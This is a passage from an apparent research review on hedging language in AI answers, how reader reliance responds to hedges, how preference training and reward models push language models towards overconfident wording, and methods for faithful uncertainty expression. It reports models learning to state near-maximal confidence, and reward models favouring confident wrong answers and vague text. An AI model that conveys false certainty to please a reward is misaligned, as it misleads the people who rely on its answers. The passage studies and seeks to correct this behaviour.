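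*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, likewise found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources they could check or when its explanation contradicted itself.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

The wording of a hedge also affects what readers think is uncertain. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw a fictional search engine's answers, four of which were correct. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether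 an answer was wrong.

| What people saw | Correct final answers when the system was right | Correct final answers when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 78% | 65% |
| System that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

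People were 64% accurate overall with a system that never hedged and 73% accurate with one that used first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was 68%, an increase that could be due to chance. People who had no system did best, at 74%, but the systems were wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them did better than the never-hedged group even when a wrong answer had no hedge (44% to 33%), but people who saw impersonal hedges did not. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. This account is tentative because the breakdown in the table was exploratory.

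### Hedges that do more harm than good

The same table shows the cost of a hedge on a right answer. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. If the system is right with probability *a*, a randomly placed hedge changes accuracy by

8.4(1 − *a*) − 3.0*a*

points, which turns negative once *a* passes about 74%. For impersonal hedges, which changed people's answers more, the same sum gives about 57%. These thresholds rest on rough estimates, but the direction is clear. The more accurate a model is, the more often an indiscriminate hedge falls on a right answer, and the more good advice it leads people to reject.

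Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested well-aimed and badly aimed hedges. They showed 210 people in Britain recorded puzzle games in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 chose and placed one. In most versions, participants could not see the board. When they read only the model's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages also described the piece precisely, and the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones, though part of that improvement came from the descriptions.

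The researchers could target those hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong. In another version, they added a hedge whenever the model's estimates of which piece the person meant were widely spread. Participants thought the model sounded about equally unsure in both versions, with average ratings of 57 and 59 out of 100. But the model's estimates predicted errors poorly. Participants could not tell mistaken hedges from useful ones, and their acceptance of right moves that carried a mistaken hedge fell from 87% to 49%.

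More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people medical answers with an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on doubtful words. The highlighting made people agree with the model more often, and the scores for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting may have increased agreement because marking a few words as doubtful makes the rest look safe, which would be the missing-hedge effect within a single answer. The displays also used different graphics and methods of estimating doubt, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these results.

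Readers may also stop noticing hedges that they see all the time. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a version of the first Marvin task to people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person answered in both languages, and hedges put the Japanese speakers off less in Japanese than in English.

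When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state its certainty, 59% of the phrases it used in Japanese were weak ones, such as the equivalent of "I think", compared with about 4% in English. People use the two languages in a similar way. If "I think" is an ordinary way to finish a sentence, readers learn little about doubt from it. A developer who counted hedges would be wrong to expect the Japanese answers to be safer, because the way readers interpreted the hedges cancelled out the difference. The frequency of hedges is a plausible explanation for how readers treat them, though a comparison of four languages cannot rule out others.

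People also relied on certain-sounding answers more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%). Among GPT-4o's certain-sounding answers to a separate set of questions, 15% were wrong in Japanese and 11% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often a reader would rely on a certain-sounding answer that is wrong, and get 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English.

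Hedges seem to have little visible effect in ordinary use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. A hedge in the chatbot's answer was associated with a 10% higher ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on. If ten users in a hundred asked after an unhedged answer, about eleven would ask after a hedged one. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was only 4% higher. The logs don't record who searched elsewhere, and chatbots may hedge most on questions that people would have checked anyway. Grok used uncertain language in 62% of its answers, so this language could hardly help users identify the few answers that most needed checking.

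### From facts to forecasts

Some of the findings may not apply to forecasts, because the controlled experiments tested only answers and moves that were already right or wrong, such as the capital Marvin named. A forecast is neither when the reader sees it. Readers may find "The ceasefire will hold" less persuasive than "The capital is Ngerulmud", because they know that nobody can be sure about the next six months, but how much less is an open question.

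A hedge is also harder to interpret when the sentence contains a probability. In "I'm not sure, but there is a 70% chance that the ceasefire will hold", the hedge could mean that the evidence is thin, the model may have misremembered the figure, or only that the ceasefire might fail, which the 70% already accounts for. A reader who counts the same doubt twice might settle on 60%, which adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that "I'm not sure" would lead some readers to blame the model, even when it accurately reports the analysts' estimate.

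Learning from experience would also be harder. In Marvin's first game, certain-sounding answers were never wrong, so a single error would have been a good reason for suspicion. But if a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 90% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one won't happen. Readers who reacted to that miss as the players did to Marvin's early errors would lose trust in a forecaster whose numbers were sound.

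Readers can't look up the answer to a forecast. If they doubt it, they can seek a second forecast, wait or prepare for both outcomes, and the best choice depends on the probability. An experiment on forecasts would therefore need to ask readers for a number, as Steyvers and colleagues did, instead of asking only whether they would rely on the sentence. Their finding about length is among the most likely to apply to forecasts, because forecasts usually come with reasons. Three paragraphs on why the ceasefire should hold could push readers' estimates well above 70%, even if the first line gives that number.

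## Whether preference training makes models sound too sure

Readers tend to trust plain statements and turn away from hedged ones, so the raters who compare answers for preference training could teach a model to leave out uncertainty. The usual explanation of overconfident models is that raters choose text that sounds sure, the reward model learns to score such text highly, and the language model learns to write it whether or not the answer is right.

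The strongest evidence concerns reward models, which clearly give lower scores to hedged answers. One set of experiments shows that training on these scores can raise a model's stated confidence almost to the maximum. It is less clear that human raters' preferences are the original cause, and models also become overconfident through kinds of training that involve no raters.

### What raters choose

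Besides running the Marvin experiments, Zhou and colleagues analysed four public collections of compared answers that developers had used to train an open reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and the fourth was synthetic. The researchers searched the texts for hedges and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and compared how often each appeared in the chosen and rejected texts.

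| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text that expressed certainty, and hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Training on these choices would push a model towards plain statements.

Raters were only slightly less likely to choose texts with hedges. If the collections contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters chose 47% of the hedged texts, compared with the 50% expected if hedges made no difference.

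Even that gap may exist because hedged answers are worse, rather than because raters dislike hedges. The models that Sadi's team tested, for example, hedged wrong answers more often than right ones. A rater who ignored hedges and always picked a right answer over a wrong one would reject those models' hedged answers about twice as often as she chose them, a far wider gap than the one in the table. Zhou and colleagues did not hold accuracy constant, so we cannot tell from their figures which explanation is right.

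Some of the dislike of hedging seems real, since the randomly placed first-person hedges in Kim's medical experiment made people less willing to use the system again. But those people were judging a whole system, not comparing two answers as a rater does.

### What reward models score highly

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model trained on those collections. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, each consisting only of an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the usual formula for turning scores into choices, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges means that the plain opening would win more than 99% of comparisons. The raters' own preference was much weaker. The test probably exaggerates the penalty for hedging, because the reward model was scoring fragments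 that never named a city.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that pairs a better and a worse reply to each request. They made two copies of each reply and added a line with a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copies, and differences in quality could not explain this because the copies were otherwise identical.

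Preferring high confidence is defensible for the better replies, since low confidence in a good answer is a fault. But the reward models also preferred high confidence for the worse replies. When the worse reply had a high confidence score and the better reply had a low one, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than they did without the scores. The requests in these tests included an instruction to state confidence, and the bias was weaker but still present without it.

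Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally lack stated confidence scores, so raters can hardly have taught this preference directly. The reward models may have generalised from a preference for confident prose or learned to associate high numbers with quality, as in a film rating of nine out of ten.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score verbal hedges. They gave the models right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. Each answer came in a blunt form, "The answer is X", and a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should rank the blunt right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the blunt wrong answer.

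| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats blunt wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats blunt wrong answer, school mathematics | Average fall in accuracy when the right answer has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32.0% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 25.4% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47.1% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35.1% | 22.6 points |
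| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 26.5% | 27.1 points |

Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the right answer outscores the wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, every reward model scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged right one in most comparisons. A reward model could reasonably score a right answer slightly lower for hedging, but not so much lower that a wrong answer beats it.

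The ranges in the table cover four sets of questions and include one exception. On a set with especially plausible wrong answers, AllenAI's model scored the hedged wrong answer above the blunt one 63% of the time.

DeBERTa, the 2023 model that Zhou and colleagues tested with fragments, has the smallest penalty here. That doesn't mean it handles hedged answers better, because it ranked even unhedged right answers above wrong ones only about half the time and so had little accuracy to lose. The other four models were near the top of a public ranking of reward models, which suggests that general improvements have not removed the bias. All of these results come from one-line answers with a single hedge at the start, and reward models may score a hedge in the middle of a long reply differently.

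### How a small bias can grow

The standard objective in preference training subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting version, which helps keep the text sensible. The penalty also limits the effect of a biased reward, but often not by much.

Suppose a model can give the same answer in a confident version or a hedged one. Let *p*₀ be the probability of the confident version before training and *p* its probability afterwards. Let *g* be the reward gap between the two versions and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

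*pg* − β[*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

The expression in square brackets measures the drift, and is zero when *p* equals *p*₀. The best value of *p* is where the slope of the whole expression is zero, which gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + *g*/β.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^(*g*/β). If *g*/β is 3, the odds rise about 20-fold. A model that used to hedge half of its answers would then hedge about 5%, and one that used to hedge 10% would hedge about 0.5%.

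The ratio of the reward gap to the penalty strength can be large even when the gap is small. Leng and colleagues set the penalty strength at 0.01 for one model and 0.05 for another. At 0.05, a reward gap of 0.15 gives a ratio of 3. Under the formula that links scores to choices, a gap of 0.15 means that raters pick the confident version 54% of the time. This is close to Zhou's data, where raters rejected 53% of the hedged texts. A preference too slight to notice in a rater could therefore remove most of a model's hedges.

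If the reward gap is the same for right and wrong answers, training removes hedges from both. If a model started with the hedging rates in Sadi's test, its rate would fall from 24.7% to 1.6% on wrong answers and from 11.1% to 0.6% on right answers. The remaining hedges would still be a useful sign of error, but more than 98% of the wrong answers would have no hedge.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training usually stops earlier. For example, Leng and colleagues made a single pass through about 20,000 requests. Developers may also rescale the rewards, which changes *g*. The calculation shows that a small bias can have a large effect, but it cannot predict how often a particular model will hedge.

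### Training one model on different rewards

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. The versions without preference training used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the versions with it did the opposite. This fits the usual explanation, but some of the versions differed in more than preference training. The Llama 2 chat models, for example, were also trained on example answers.

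Leng and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran their own training. They started with versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B trained on example answers but not on preferences. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence. They then measured calibration error as the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

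They report that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. These covered six sets of questions, each answered with and without written reasoning.

Calibration error fell mainly because the answers improved. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Calculated this way, stated confidence on school mathematics with written reasoning rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. By the same calculation, stated confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 percentage points. The model's stated confidence was between 86% and 99% before any preference training, so most of its overconfidence predated that training. Without written reasoning, Mistral-7B's calibration error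 rose on five of the six sets, but by less than two points each time.

In those runs, no training request asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could rarely reward a high one. The researchers then repeated the training with a quarter of the single-question requests asking the model to state its confidence. They did this with the ordinary reward model and with two repairs.

PPO-M, the first repair, changes the reward model. The researchers took pairs of chosen and rejected answers, made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each, and trained the reward model further to minimise

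−ln σ(*r*(chosen, high) − *r*(chosen, low)) − ln σ(*r*(rejected, low) − *r*(rejected, high)),

where *r* is the reward and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The loss falls when a chosen answer scores better with high confidence and a rejected answer scores better with low confidence.

PPO-C keeps the ordinary reward model but corrects its scores. It removes the confidence line from the reply, obtains a reward *r̂* for what is left, and calculates

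*r* = *r̂* + *w*(*r̂* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Here *m* is a moving average of recent rewards, *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* sets the size of the correction, normally 2. At a stated confidence of 90%, an answer that scores one point above the average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below it loses 0.8.

The table gives Llama3-8B's calibration errors in percentage points for answers without written reasoning:

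| Questions | Before preference training | Ordinary training | Confidence requested, ordinary reward model | Confidence requested, PPO-M | Confidence requested, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Popular misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
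| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

When the ordinary reward model scored replies that included a confidence rating, Llama3-8B learned to give ratings close to the maximum. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to between 98.8% and 100% on every dataset, so almost all of its ratings must have been ten out of ten.

PPO-M used the same requests with a different reward model, and the error was lower on all six sets. Accuracy differed by less than three points, so better answers cannot explain the improvement. PPO-M also lowered Mistral-7B's error on all six sets. This comparison is the best evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model's stated confidence too high.

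Strengthening the correction by raising *w* from 0.5 to 2 reduced PPO-C's calibration error from 15.5 to 4.6 points on common-sense questions and from 44.3 to 34.9 on questions about popular misconceptions. Its score on a test of general conversation fell from 8.03 to 7.87.

The repairs did more to lower confidence overall than to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. With PPO-M, a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one 49% to 61% of the time, depending on the questions, compared with 50% by guessing. Both repairs can still reward confidence in a wrong answer that reads well, because neither uses the correct answers. PPO-M relies on which answer the data mark as chosen, and PPO-C on whether the reward model gives an above-average score.

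PPO-C also gives models no incentive to state moderate probabilities. Its correction is linear in *s*, so a model does best by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. Under a Brier score, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 70%.

Leng and colleagues adapted PPO-M for training that skips the separate reward model. On questions about popular misconceptions, again without written reasoning, the adapted method reduced the calibration error of another version of Mistral-7B from 29.1 to 10.4 points. Ordinary training on the same extra data reduced it to 21.2, so the extra data account for part of the gain. On science exam questions, the adapted method did worse than ordinary training, with an error of 9.7 points against 1.5.

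### Removing the penalty for hedges

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers, *h*, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers collected the lists for hedged and blunt versions of the same answers and averaged each group. They then subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction, *d*, that represents hedging. For any new text, they calculated

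*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*)*d*

and scored *h*′ instead of *h*. The subtraction removes whatever part of the list lies along the hedging direction.

Hedging the right answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, but now lowered it by almost nothing. On school mathematics, the share of cases in which Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the blunt wrong one rose from 26.5% to 68.1%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general test, stayed at 70.1%. The penalty for hedges therefore seems largely separate from how the reward models judge quality.

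The change also had a modest effect on other kinds of text. It reversed a reward model's choice in 257 comparisons on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in the newly preferred answers at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the old choices, on a scale starting at 1.

Removing the direction can also discard useful information. When the four newer reward models ranked the blunt answers correctly, they scored the blunt right answer above its hedged version at least 85% of the time before the change, and between 56% and 77% of the time after it, depending on the model and questions. In a related test, the researchers removed the directions for low, medium and high stated confidence. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, this raised the correlation between the confidence label the model scored highest and whether it had picked the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B,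 the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, but a weaker version of the change avoided that loss.

The researchers showed that developers can largely remove a reward model's penalty for hedges by correcting its scores. They did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so they did not show how much more often such a model would hedge.

### Other causes of overconfidence

Other kinds of training can also make models overconfident. In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics and tested it on competition problems. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%. Its calibration error, measured only in the bands where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312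 to 0.362.

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. A preference for confident prose cannot be the cause, because no rater took part. If a model gives a right answer 70% of the time and wrong answers 30% of the time, its expected reward is 0.7. Shifting probability from the wrong answers to the right one raises the reward, which is highest when the model gives a single right answer with probability 1. Nothing rewards the model for keeping some probability on other answers. On new problems, it may then give a wrong answer just as high a probability.

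Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found a similar effect across several kinds of training. In all three model families they tested, the fully trained models were more overconfident than their base versions, which had only learned to predict text. For one family, Olmo2, they also examined versions from later stages of training, and every one was worse calibrated than the base model. Preference training may contribute to this, but learning from example answers also worsens calibration.

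In the same study, the base models' probabilities for the trained models' answers were often better calibrated than the trained models' own. For the trained Llama 3.1's answers to trivia questions, the calibration error was 3.1 points using the base model's probabilities and 17.3 using the trained model's. Readers don't see these token probabilities, which can rise without any change in the model's wording. A model can also drop its hedges without its probabilities rising.

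Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either in the user's message or as the model's own reply. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own reply, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The effect varied widely between models. When asked to state its confidence as a percentage, the larger Llama model was only 1.5 points more confident in its own replies, while the larger Qwen model was 35 points more confident.

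In a separate test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the training after text prediction added about 13 points to the calibration error, and the chat format added almost 3 more. The trained models had been through several stages of training, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from raters' preferences.

Benchmarks may also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose argument Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and zero by admitting that it does not know. This explains why developers who aim for high scores would train models to answer every question, but it explains the missing hedges less well, because a benchmark that marks only the final answer gives "Perhaps it's Ngerulmud" the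 same credit as "It's Ngerulmud".

Reward models sometimes favour vague answers over specific ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared specific answers, mostly to questions about research on language technology, with vaguer rewrites. Three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority judgement on more than half of the pairs, and favoured the vague versions much more often than people did.

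Rewards can penalize hedges and still favor vague text, because vague text can sound sure. "Talks, monitors and outside pressure all affect the ceasefire" contains no hedge, and it is true whether the ceasefire has a 20% or a 90% chance of holding. A model trained on such rewards could learn to avoid both expressing doubt and making claims that might prove wrong. When turning a forecast into prose, it would then write a confident paragraph that omits the probability.

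The same study suggests how a slight preference among raters can become a strong bias in a reward model. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. The five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. When the researchers added examples that favoured the plainer or more specific answers and trained the models further, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Something similar may have happened with hedges, where raters showed a small preference and the reward models a large one, but nobody in these studies traced that preference from the training data to the reward models' scores.

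It is hard to say how much of a current model's overconfidence comes from preference training, because the training experiments used small open models and developers now combine several kinds of training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed how preference training affected calibration, but later reports have not.

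### When someone else supplies the probability

Almost all of this evidence concerns a model's doubt about its own answer. None of these experiments gave a model a probability, such as the analysts' 70% for the ceasefire, and tested whether preference training changed how the model put that number into words.

The bias might not apply when a model is putting a numerical forecast into prose. A reward model that reads the request along with the reply could mark down "The ceasefire will hold" for contradicting the 70% forecast in the request. "There is a 70% chance that the ceasefire will hold" is itself a definite statement, without the first-person admission of doubt that Fein and colleagues tested. But a reward model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" might also penalise "probably" or "may", even when those words accurately report the forecast.

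Preference training probably puts statements of confidence in an estimate at greater risk than statements of likelihood. "We have low confidence in this judgment because our reporting comes from only one side" looks much more like a hedge than "70%" does. If reward models do not distinguish between the two kinds of doubt, training could preserve the number and remove the warning about the evidence. The nine models Cerda-Mardini's team tested expressed likelihood better than certainty, but the study compared finished models, so it cannot show which stage of training was responsible. The same loss may occur without raters, since AFDBench's fixed rules for weather text gave no credit for conveying how far the forecasts disagreed.

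A direct test could start by giving the reward model a request that contains the 70% forecast and the range from 55% to 80%, then comparing its scores for three replies. One would give both the number and the range, another only the number, and the third would say that the ceasefire will hold. The scores would show whether the reward model favours leaving out uncertainty that the request states. Researchers could then train copies of one language model with the ordinary and the repaired reward models, have each copy write up the same forecasts, and ask readers what probability they took from each sentence. If the ordinary reward model causes the overconfidence, readers' estimates should be further above 70% for the copy trained with it.

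## Training and prompting models to word their uncertainty faithfully

Fixing a reward model can stop it from penalising hedges, but it does not teach a language model which hedge to use. Other methods try to teach this by comparing what the model writes with how consistent its answers are, what probability a reader takes from the text, or how often its answers are right. Most do well on their own measures, but only one of these studies asked people what probabilities they took from the text, and it selected those people carefully.

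### Agreement with the model's own answers

Yona and colleagues score an answer by the gap between how decisive it sounds and how consistently the model repeats it. They sort answers into ten bands by consistency, average the scores within each band and give every band equal weight, because a simple average would give a high score to a model that never hedges but is consistent. With equal weighting, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, and a model whose decisiveness always matches its consistency scores 1.

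The five GPT and Gemini models tested in 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without instructions to hedge. Asking the models to hedge when unsure raised Gemini Ultra's score from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure, but only to 0.59 on ordinary users' questions. Even in the best cases, the hedges were only weakly related to how consistent the models' answers were.

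The researchers also asked models to be less specific when unsure, for example by giving a decade instead of a year. This barely changed the scores. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) also explores trading detail for reliability. In a forecast, being less specific can change the event being predicted. "The ceasefire will hold for a month" is a safer claim than one about six months, but it doesn't tell readers whether the ceasefire will last six months.

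The 0.5 baseline makes some scores look more impressive than they are. Suppose a model says every answer has an even chance of being right. If consistency is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between stated confidence and consistency is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75 without distinguishing between its answers. A score in the 0.70s is therefore good evidence of faithful wording only if the hedges also vary with consistency.

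*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers after adding suitable hedges. The method has five steps:

1. Sample an answer to a question. The researchers sampled ten per question and put each through the remaining steps.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in training because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim.
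3. Find the share of the other answers that do not contradict the claim.
4. Look up a hedge for that share in a table based on the human averages that Vogel's team compiled. For example, the table gives "likely" for shares above 55% and up to 70%, and "certain" for those above 90%.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge and add it to the training data.

The method does not need the correct answers. The researchers applied it to three open models, using 5,654 PopQA questions, and then tested the models on other questions from the same set:

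| Model | No request to hedge | Request to hedge | Trained, hedge after the answer | Trained, hedge within the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

These scores are close to the 0.75 that a model would score by always saying "even chance", but the larger OLMo2 model used the whole table of hedges. If it had used the same mix of hedges at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, so its hedges must have tracked its consistency to a useful degree.

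Some of the resulting sentences would still mislead people. The table gives "impossible" for shares of 10% or less, and the larger OLMo2 model used that hedge in 34% of its PopQA answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it said it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. A reader could take this as evidence against Elsley, when the model didn't know the answer. "I don't know, but one guess is Bryan Elsley" would be clearer.

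GPT-5 judged how decisive the answers sounded, using examples that matched the training table. A model trained on a different list of hedges scored 0.80, with GPT-5's examples changed to match that list. This shows that a model can learn a table of hedges, but not that people would infer the same probabilities from its sentences.

Prompts can also improve the scores without training. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge. Even with the best of several simple requests for each set, they reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

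MetaFaith uses GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write standing instructions for the model being tested. The most effective instructions described an assistant that is very aware of what it does and does not know, and gave examples of hedges. They raised models' average scores by up to 0.24 compared with simply asking them to hedge, with little change in accuracy.

The researchers examined four models more closely on PopQA. Giving the models examples of hedges without the description of self-awareness produced between half and three-quarters of the improvement. None of the four scored above 0.75 with the full instructions, so judging by the scores alone, the models could have hedged almost everything. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time, but that doesn't show what probabilities they inferred from the answers.

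Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the model that judges decisiveness. Liu and colleagues compared such judgments with people's ratings of hedge phrases and found a correlation of 0.67 for their own method and 0.21 for the method from Yona's 2024 study.

Making a model's confidence match its accuracy can conflict with making its wording match its consistency. When Liu and colleagues combined a request to hedge with each of two existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other. A model that never hedges should score about 0.5, so poor hedging alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, and the conflict may be smaller than they suggest.

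If the forecast is supplied, like the analysts' 70%, a developer would have to use that figure in step 3 instead of the model's consistency. Otherwise, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would add "certain" to any sentence the model wrote every time.

### What the reader then believes

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge a text by the forecasts people make after reading it. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the probabilities that reader forms from its text are calibrated.

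This objective comes closest to the problem of wording a forecast because it scores *q*, the probability the reader ends up with. A paragraph can lose reward for a misleading explanation or an omitted risk even if every probability word is correct. If readers take "very likely" to mean 70%, the objective also favors using that phrase for a 70% chance, even if an official scale defines it differently.

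Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first had an early version of the model write eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2 combined these into one paragraph that expressed more or less confidence in each claim depending on how often it appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs gave the same name, for instance, the summary might report it with 75% confidence. The researchers then trained the model to write such summaries itself.

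In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph, and a stand-in reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was essentially ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer:

| Reader's probability for the correct answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 10% | −2.30 |

Like the Brier score, this reward is best on average when the reader's probabilities are accurate.

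The researchers then showed human readers paragraphs on 1,008 trivia questions:

| How the model learned | Readers' top answers that were right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers, no stated confidence | 59.6% | 40.4 points |
| Summaries with stated confidence | 57.4% | 16.3 points |
| Summaries, then reward for the reader's forecasts | 60.1% | 11.6 points |

The model in the first row gave readers almost no reason for doubt, so its calibration error was the share of wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from learning to state confidence at all. The reader-based reward reduced the error by another 5 points.

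The stand-in reader was a pair of language models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts, because asking people to read every paragraph during training would have been slow and expensive. A single stand-in cannot represent readers who disagree about a word, as the Canadian intelligence analysts did about "likely". A reward based on many such readers would penalise words they interpret differently and favour clearer wording. But with a stand-in that always reads "likely" as 70%, writing "likely" would earn as much reward as writing "70%".

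A stand-in reader also lacks a person's own beliefs about the subject, and training can favour text that it interprets correctly but people misread. To limit this risk, Band and colleagues penalised large departures from the first-stage model and checked the results with human readers.

The researchers screened those readers strictly. Of 117 crowd workers who took a short test, 32 gave the expected answers, and the researchers selected 15 of these after an hour-long test. They asked everyone to read the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. They later removed five readers whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. Many of the model's statements of confidence were percentages, so the results are stronger evidence that careful readers can find and use a percentage than that ordinary readers understand words like "probably".

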